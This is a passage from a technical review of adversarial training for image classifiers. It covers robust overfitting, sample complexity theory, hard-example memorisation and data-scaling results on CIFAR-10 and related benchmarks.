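Li and Li also tracked the two kinds of feature on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They rebuilt images to match the internal representations of either a standard or an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network and measured its accuracy on each rebuilt set during training. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the robust set and kept it low on the non-robust set. However, the rebuilt robust images can still contain non-robust features, a problem Crawford and colleagues also found with filtered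 images. Li and Li's theorems also assume a one-step attack and enough examples for the network to generalise almost perfectly, so they exclude the conditions under which AFO would arise.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested which features a small network drops. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The network compressed 100 input features into 20 dimensions and tried to reconstruct them. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and called them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of four levels of sparsity (how rarely features were active), while the standard network dropped none at two of those levels.

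The match was exact, but the experiment's design made strong and weak features easy to separate. The ℓ2 budget was a tenth of the average input's length. At the highest sparsity, this was about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. A weak feature also contributes about 900 times less to the squared error than a strong one, so ignoring it increases the error very little. Elimadi notes that reconstruction differs from classification, and he did not vary the amount of data. The experiment shows that the network selectively removes features that the attack overwhelms, but it cannot show whether a network treats a chance pattern as a robust feature.

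### Hard examples and memorised features

Lee and colleagues (2026) return to that question by asking which training images cause robust overfitting. They rank CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassifies them during training and call the most often misclassified ones hard examples. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100 of adversarial training, the network's robust accuracy started to rise on the hardest 10,000 training images and to fall on test images. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 training images did not change.

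They then removed images from the training set for the rest of the run:

| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing a fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, but the gain depended on which fifth was removed. The network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when they were in the training set, but scored 0% on them when they were not.

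Standard training on the hardest 10,000 images reached 77.6% accuracy on ordinary test images, almost as much as the 78.5% from the easiest 10,000. With adversarial training, the hard images gave 19.9% standard accuracy and a robust accuracy of 8.7%, which is below chance. The easy images gave 61.6% and 39.6%. Hard images therefore contain plenty of information about their classes, but almost none that remains useful under attack.

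To explain this, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce a "memorization feature", which appears only in hard examples. Its mean is above the budget in the training set but below it in new data. It is therefore a non-robust feature that adversarial training keeps because poor sampling makes it look robust. The later theory thus retains the first half of AFO.

The second half of the linear account does not explain neural networks. In the 2020 theory, the best classifier keeps some weight on well-sampled weak features. The 2026 theory assumes that the best classifier puts weight only on the robust feature, which agrees with the calculation for budgets of at least η.

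Their Theorem 6, which says that adding hard examples lowers accuracy on normal ones, needs the model's constant bias term to be nonzero, an assumption that is easy to miss. Normal examples have a memorization feature of zero, so after adversarial training only the robust feature and the bias affect their predictions. If the bias is zero, as the symmetry between the two classes would suggest, the number of hard examples makes no difference. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that hard examples do harm.

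Their remedy softens labels in proportion to each image's difficulty. They compared it with uniform smoothing of the same average amount, testing both against a strong adaptive version of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 51.8% without smoothing, 52.0% with uniform smoothing and 54.0% with proportional smoothing. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 27.4%, 27.7% and 29.3%. So soft labels helped mainly when they discouraged the network from fitting images that it could only memorise. This nearly reverses the 2020 rationale that soft labels help by preserving weak features.

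The method also spreads the softened part of each label evenly over the wrong classes, so the labels carry no information about which classes are similar. It still did about as well as knowledge distillation combined with weight averaging (54.0% against 53.5%), so preserving shared features cannot be the only way that soft labels reduce robust overfitting.

On SVHN, proportional smoothing raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 52.9% to 76.5%, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under the stronger attack. Softened labels can therefore make a network look much more robust under a weak attack than it really is, which is another reason to discount the original AVmixup results.

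### An experiment that would test AFO directly

None of these studies varies the sample size while tracking how much a network relies on features of known strength. A researcher could do this by adding patterns to photographs from two classes. Each pattern would be a small checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels in its own patch. Its strength would vary across images, with a mean of +2/255 in one class and −2/255 in the other. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift that strength by 8/255, so every pattern is non-robust.

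Half the patterns would serve as the poorly sampled features. The researcher would choose their strengths in the training images to have means of ±12/255 and little spread. The strengths of the other half would match their true distribution. A second set of runs would draw all the strengths at random, with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images, to show how often convincing imitators arise by chance.

At each checkpoint, the researcher would vary the strength of one pattern in new images and record how much the network's score changed. AFO predicts that after the learning rate falls, reliance on the well-sampled patterns shrinks, reliance on the imitators persists, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack declines. If memorisation is the cause, reliance on the imitators should grow during the decline, regardless of how reliance on the well-sampled patterns changes. If the loss of shared features is the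 cause, robust accuracy should fall even in runs without imitators, and it should fall less with two classes than with many.

Two interventions would test the two halves of the theory separately. The first draws new strengths for the imitators partway through training, so that they no longer look robust. The second adds a penalty that keeps reliance on the well-sampled patterns at its earlier level. AFO, as Lee and colleagues stated it, predicts that both interventions raise robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The linear calculation predicts that only the first does at that budget, and that the second helps only when the budget is below 2/255.

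## How the outcome changes as the training set grows

Chance correlations shrink as a training set grows, so more data should reduce the harm that adversarial training does in small samples. Some theoretical results support this for robust accuracy, although achieving robust accuracy takes far more examples than achieving standard accuracy. In other theoretical results, adversarial training can fall further behind standard training in standard accuracy as the training set grows.

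### Why robust accuracy needs more examples

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues with d features, learning takes one example for standard accuracy and roughly √d for ℓ∞-robust accuracy. The gap comes from how errors in the weights add up.

Suppose every feature has a mean of size 1 and noise σ, and the classifier uses the sample correlations from n examples as its weights. Each weight then has an error of about σ/√n. On a clean input these errors partly cancel, because some raise the score and others lower it. Under an ℓ∞ attack they do not cancel, because the attack takes ε times the absolute value of every weight off the margin. When the errors are large, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack costs about 0.8εσ/√n per feature. The signal contributes 1 per feature, which is more than the attack takes away only if

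n > 0.64·ε²σ²

The one-example result allows σ to grow in proportion to d^(1/4). At that rate, σ² and the number of examples needed for robustness both grow as √d.

For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Signal left per feature after the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | −1.03 | Almost 0% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | −0.08 | 29% |
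| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.25 | 99.6% |

With 160,000 features and σ = 10, one example still gives about the same standard accuracy, but it takes four times as many examples to reduce the drop in accuracy under attack to the same level.

Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound that rules out a much better learning algorithm. In their proof, they draw the features' means from a standard normal distribution. The attacker computes the best estimate of each mean from the n training examples and shifts every input against its label by exactly these estimates. Given only the training sample, attacked inputs from the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier learned from it gets about half of them wrong.

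This attack fits the budget only if the largest estimate is no greater than ε. With few examples the estimates stay close to zero and the attack is cheap, while more data makes them larger. The robust error of any algorithm is therefore at least

½ · P[ √(n/(σ² + n)) · max |vⱼ| ≤ ε ]

where the vⱼ are d independent standard normal variables. With d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, this gives a robust error of at least 49.7% after one example but guarantees almost nothing after three. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows with d than for predicting the number of examples in a particular task.

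The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, each pixel is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robust accuracy than for standard accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack that changes each pixel by less than 1, so one example can be enough for both kinds of accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding layer to an MNIST network, it needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

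Their other experiments agree with the Gaussian model. A network trained on CIFAR-10 fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. At nearly every test budget, the largest training budget gave the highest robust accuracy. Clarysse and colleagues found otherwise for directed attacks with small training sets, but their theorem does not cover the ℓ∞ attacks used in these experiments.

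### When more data widens the gap in standard accuracy

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) asked whether adversarial training catches up with standard training on clean inputs as the training set grows. In their main model, feature j has mean μⱼy and standard deviation σⱼ. The loss is the negative of the margin, and every weight must lie between −W and W.

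With this loss, standard training gives each feature the full weight W, with the sign of its sample correlation cⱼ. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget maximises

wⱼcⱼ − ε|wⱼ|

for each feature, so the best weight is W·sign(cⱼ) if |cⱼ| exceeds ε and zero otherwise. This is the familiar threshold rule, except that features above the threshold keep their full weight.

Since cⱼ has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ/√n, we can calculate how much a feature adds to the clean margin on average. For W = 1, and leaving out the subscripts, standard training gives

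μ·[2Φ(√n·μ/σ) − 1]

and adversarial training gives

μ·[Φ(√n(μ − ε)/σ) − Φ(−√n(μ + ε)/σ)]

With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the values Chen and colleagues used for their plots, the average clean margins are:

| Training examples | Standard training | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial, ε = 0.9 | Adversarial, ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
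| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At ε = 0.5, the gap between the two methods widens until there are about 14 examples and then closes. At ε = 0.9, it widens until about 24 examples and closes slowly. Standard training only has to learn that the feature's mean is above zero, while adversarial training has to learn that it is above 0.9, which takes many more examples. Chen and colleagues prove that the widening stage lasts for a number of examples of order

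(σ/μ)² · log(1/(1 − ε/μ))

which grows without limit as ε approaches μ.

When ε is larger than μ, the gap never closes. In a small sample, the feature's correlation sometimes exceeds the budget by chance, and adversarial training keeps the feature. In a large sample, the correlation settles at its true value, which is below the budget, and the feature loses its weight. Because the feature is useful on clean inputs, the small-sample error improved clean accuracy, and more data removes that benefit. The result is the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that occurs with unlimited data.

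### Three regimes for the attacker's strength

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, used the same model but looked at the adversarially trained classifier's own loss on clean inputs, without comparing it with standard training. Their Theorem 1 describes three regimes. If all features have the same mean μ₀ and the same noise, the regimes are:

| Training budget | Clean loss as the training set grows |
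|---|---|
| Below δ₁μ₀ | Always falls |
| Between δ₂μ₀ and μ₀ | Falls, rises, then falls again |
| μ₀ or more | Eventually rises and keeps rising |

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are constants between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. The pattern in the middle row is called double descent. Its rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ₀.

Min and colleagues explain the regimes by two opposing effects of extra data. A larger sample represents the population better, but it also gives the attacker more examples to corrupt. Under a weak attack, the benefit always outweighs the harm. Under a strong attack, the harm eventually outweighs the benefit, and under an attack of intermediate strength it does so only over a limited range of sample sizes.

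However, the formula for adversarial training does not produce double descent. When ε is below μ, Φ(√n(μ − ε)/σ) rises with n and Φ(−√n(μ + ε)/σ) falls, so the clean margin improves with every added example. In the earlier table, the values for ε = 0.9 increase steadily with n. The middle regime therefore cannot occur if training finds the exact minimum of the worst-case loss.

All three regimes do appear under a slightly different rule, in which a feature with a sample correlation below the budget gets the full weight with the wrong sign instead of a weight of zero. A developer would get this classifier by attacking a standard classifier once and then retraining on the perturbed examples without updating the attack. This is the first round of the alternating procedure that Balcan and colleagues studied. With μ = 1 and σ = 2 again, the average clean margins under this rule are:

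| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.68 | −0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Double descent now appears at ε = 0.9. With 16 examples, the sample correlation is nearly always positive but often below 0.9, so the weight often has the wrong sign. With 400 examples, the correlation is usually above 0.9, so the weight usually has the right sign. At ε = 1.1, the correlation settles below 1.1 as the training set grows, so more data makes the wrong sign certain. Under this rule, the middle regime begins at about 0.7μ₀.

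The same rule explains an oddity in Chen and colleagues' theorem, which gives a limiting gap of 2μW per feature when ε exceeds μ. The gap is this large because the feature's weight is reversed, and dropping the feature would produce a gap of only μW. Their conclusions about when the gap widens and narrows are still correct, because the reversed weights double the gap at every sample size.

The strong regime doesn't depend on this rule. At ε = 1.1, the exact formula also gives a clean margin that rises briefly and then falls towards zero.

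The linear loss can change while every prediction, and therefore the error rate, stays the same. Min and colleagues therefore built a second model to study the error rate directly. Its inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive example at height μ and a negative one at height −μ. The classifier is a boundary whose height can differ from column to column. It stays at zero, which separates the two classes, unless the training data shift it.

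If the attacker can move an example up or down by more than 2μ, the boundary must drop below −μ to protect a positive training example. This puts the negative example in that column on the wrong side. The classifier therefore misclassifies one of the two examples in each column that appears in the training set, and none in the other columns. With ten columns, the standard error is 5% after one training example, 33% after ten and almost 50% after 50.

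More data raises the standard error but lowers the robust error. In a column missing from the training set, the boundary is at zero and an attack can push both examples across it, so the robust error is 100%. In the other columns it is 50%. The theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Min and colleagues concern only clean inputs, so they do not conflict with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that more data helps under attack.

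### Extra images for neural networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers who wanted more had to find or create them. In 2019, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by Carmon and colleagues, applied robust self-training to extra unlabelled images. The Gaussian example shows why this can work. A classifier trained on one labelled example labels new inputs with 99.99% accuracy, so nine unlabelled inputs are almost as good as nine labelled ones. These ten examples are enough for 99.6% robust accuracy.

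*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public ranking of robust image classifiers, based mainly on AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Carmon and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 59.5%. This is about six points above Rice and colleagues' network, which had a different design and was trained without extra images.

Several later teams used the same large network design, WideResNet-70-16, which makes their results easier to compare:

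| Training data | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With additional images | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| With images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The first two networks come from the same paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, so they give the cleanest comparison. Training on additional images raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and standard accuracy by almost six. Later methods changed more than the data, so the data may not account for all of the further improvement.

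The generated images came from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* raised the best robust accuracy for this design to 70.7% with images from a newer diffusion model. By then, adversarially trained networks were about eight points more accurate on clean images than the 2020 network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. So at this budget, more data also improved standard accuracy, with no sign of the regime in which more data lowers it.

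The out-of-distribution images that Lee, Park and colleagues added in 2021 help only by reducing the weight the network gives to non-robust features. They cannot improve its estimate of what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

### Scaling laws and the current limit

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on the amount of training data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. To these results they fitted the formula

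L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is a test loss that combines clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images.

B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. A poor generator leaves a higher loss than a good one would, even with unlimited images. The most efficient way to use extra computing power was mainly to enlarge the network when the images were poor, and to enlarge the network and the training set at nearly the same rate when they were good.

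These experiments help separate the effect of memorising particular images from other causes of robust error. Lee and colleagues blame such memorisation for robust overfitting in ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough images for the network to see nearly all of them only once, which gave it little chance to memorise them, yet much of the robust error remained. The generator itself learned from a limited set of photographs, though, so chance patterns in those photographs could survive in millions of generated images.

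Their largest network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% standard accuracy. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used. This long extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that adding images and computing power alone will not close the gap soon.

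Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove with any amount of training data, because an attack can change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. A picture of a horse, for instance, may stop looking like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer match their labels. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would therefore score only about 90%. The study was small, so this figure is approximate.

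Their network still leads the May 2026 copy of the RobustBench table, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a higher accuracy of 75.3% under AutoAttack for MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network to suppress small variations in its features. Croce and colleagues list the same network at 73.1%. They aim to report the lowest accuracy under any known attack, so the difference is probably due to an attack stronger than AutoAttack. The best robust accuracy has therefore risen by only about three points since 2023.

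Recent studies agree that more data still helps, with diminishing returns. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million generated images and found that increasing their number remained important. Training the classifier on the diffusion model's internal representations as well further improved both standard and robust accuracy, so the images alone do not provide all the useful information in the diffusion model.

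*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks designed to limit how quickly their output can change as the input changes. This limit makes it possible to prove that no attack within the budget will succeed on a given image. The paper reports that on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about five percentage points to the share of images with such a proof. At that rate, a five-point gain would take 10,000 extra images when the training set has 10,000, but 10 million extra when it has 10 million.

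*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) also found slow improvement in a larger survey of 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the average success rate of attacks, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of 13.4 points. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the effect of data alone is uncertain. The result offers little guidance on how adversarial training scales, because most of the models had standard training and the attacks, such as geometric masks and changes of artistic style, had no fixed perturbation budget.

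### The accuracy that more data has not recovered

Bunzel compared the standard accuracy of 186 robust models with that of models trained in the standard way. The ten CIFAR-10 models most robust to ℓ∞ attacks average 93.7% standard accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model. Part of that gap comes from network design. A smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 96.0% with standard training, and the version trained adversarially on generated images in 2023 reaches 92.4%. This comparison may still understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because standard training could use generated images too.

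On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models average 74.9% accuracy, 21 points below the best standard model. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which would make sampling error larger. It also has ten times as many classes, many of them similar, so a network may need more of the fine detail that an attacker can alter. Bunzel's figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

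The effect of the budget is easier to study, because the training set can stay the same. Across the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by an average of 7.6 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with models of the same or similar design. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows a weaker attack, the average drop was 3.5 points. The two groups contain different models, but Lee and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they tested one network at several ℓ∞ budgets.

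The threshold rule predicts this when weak features carry real information. More examples make the estimate of a feature's correlation more precise but do not raise the correlation above the budget. Part of the remaining gap may still come from imperfect generators and networks that are too small. To recover the accuracy lost with informative weak features, a developer would have to train against a smaller budget or an attack that does not alter those features.
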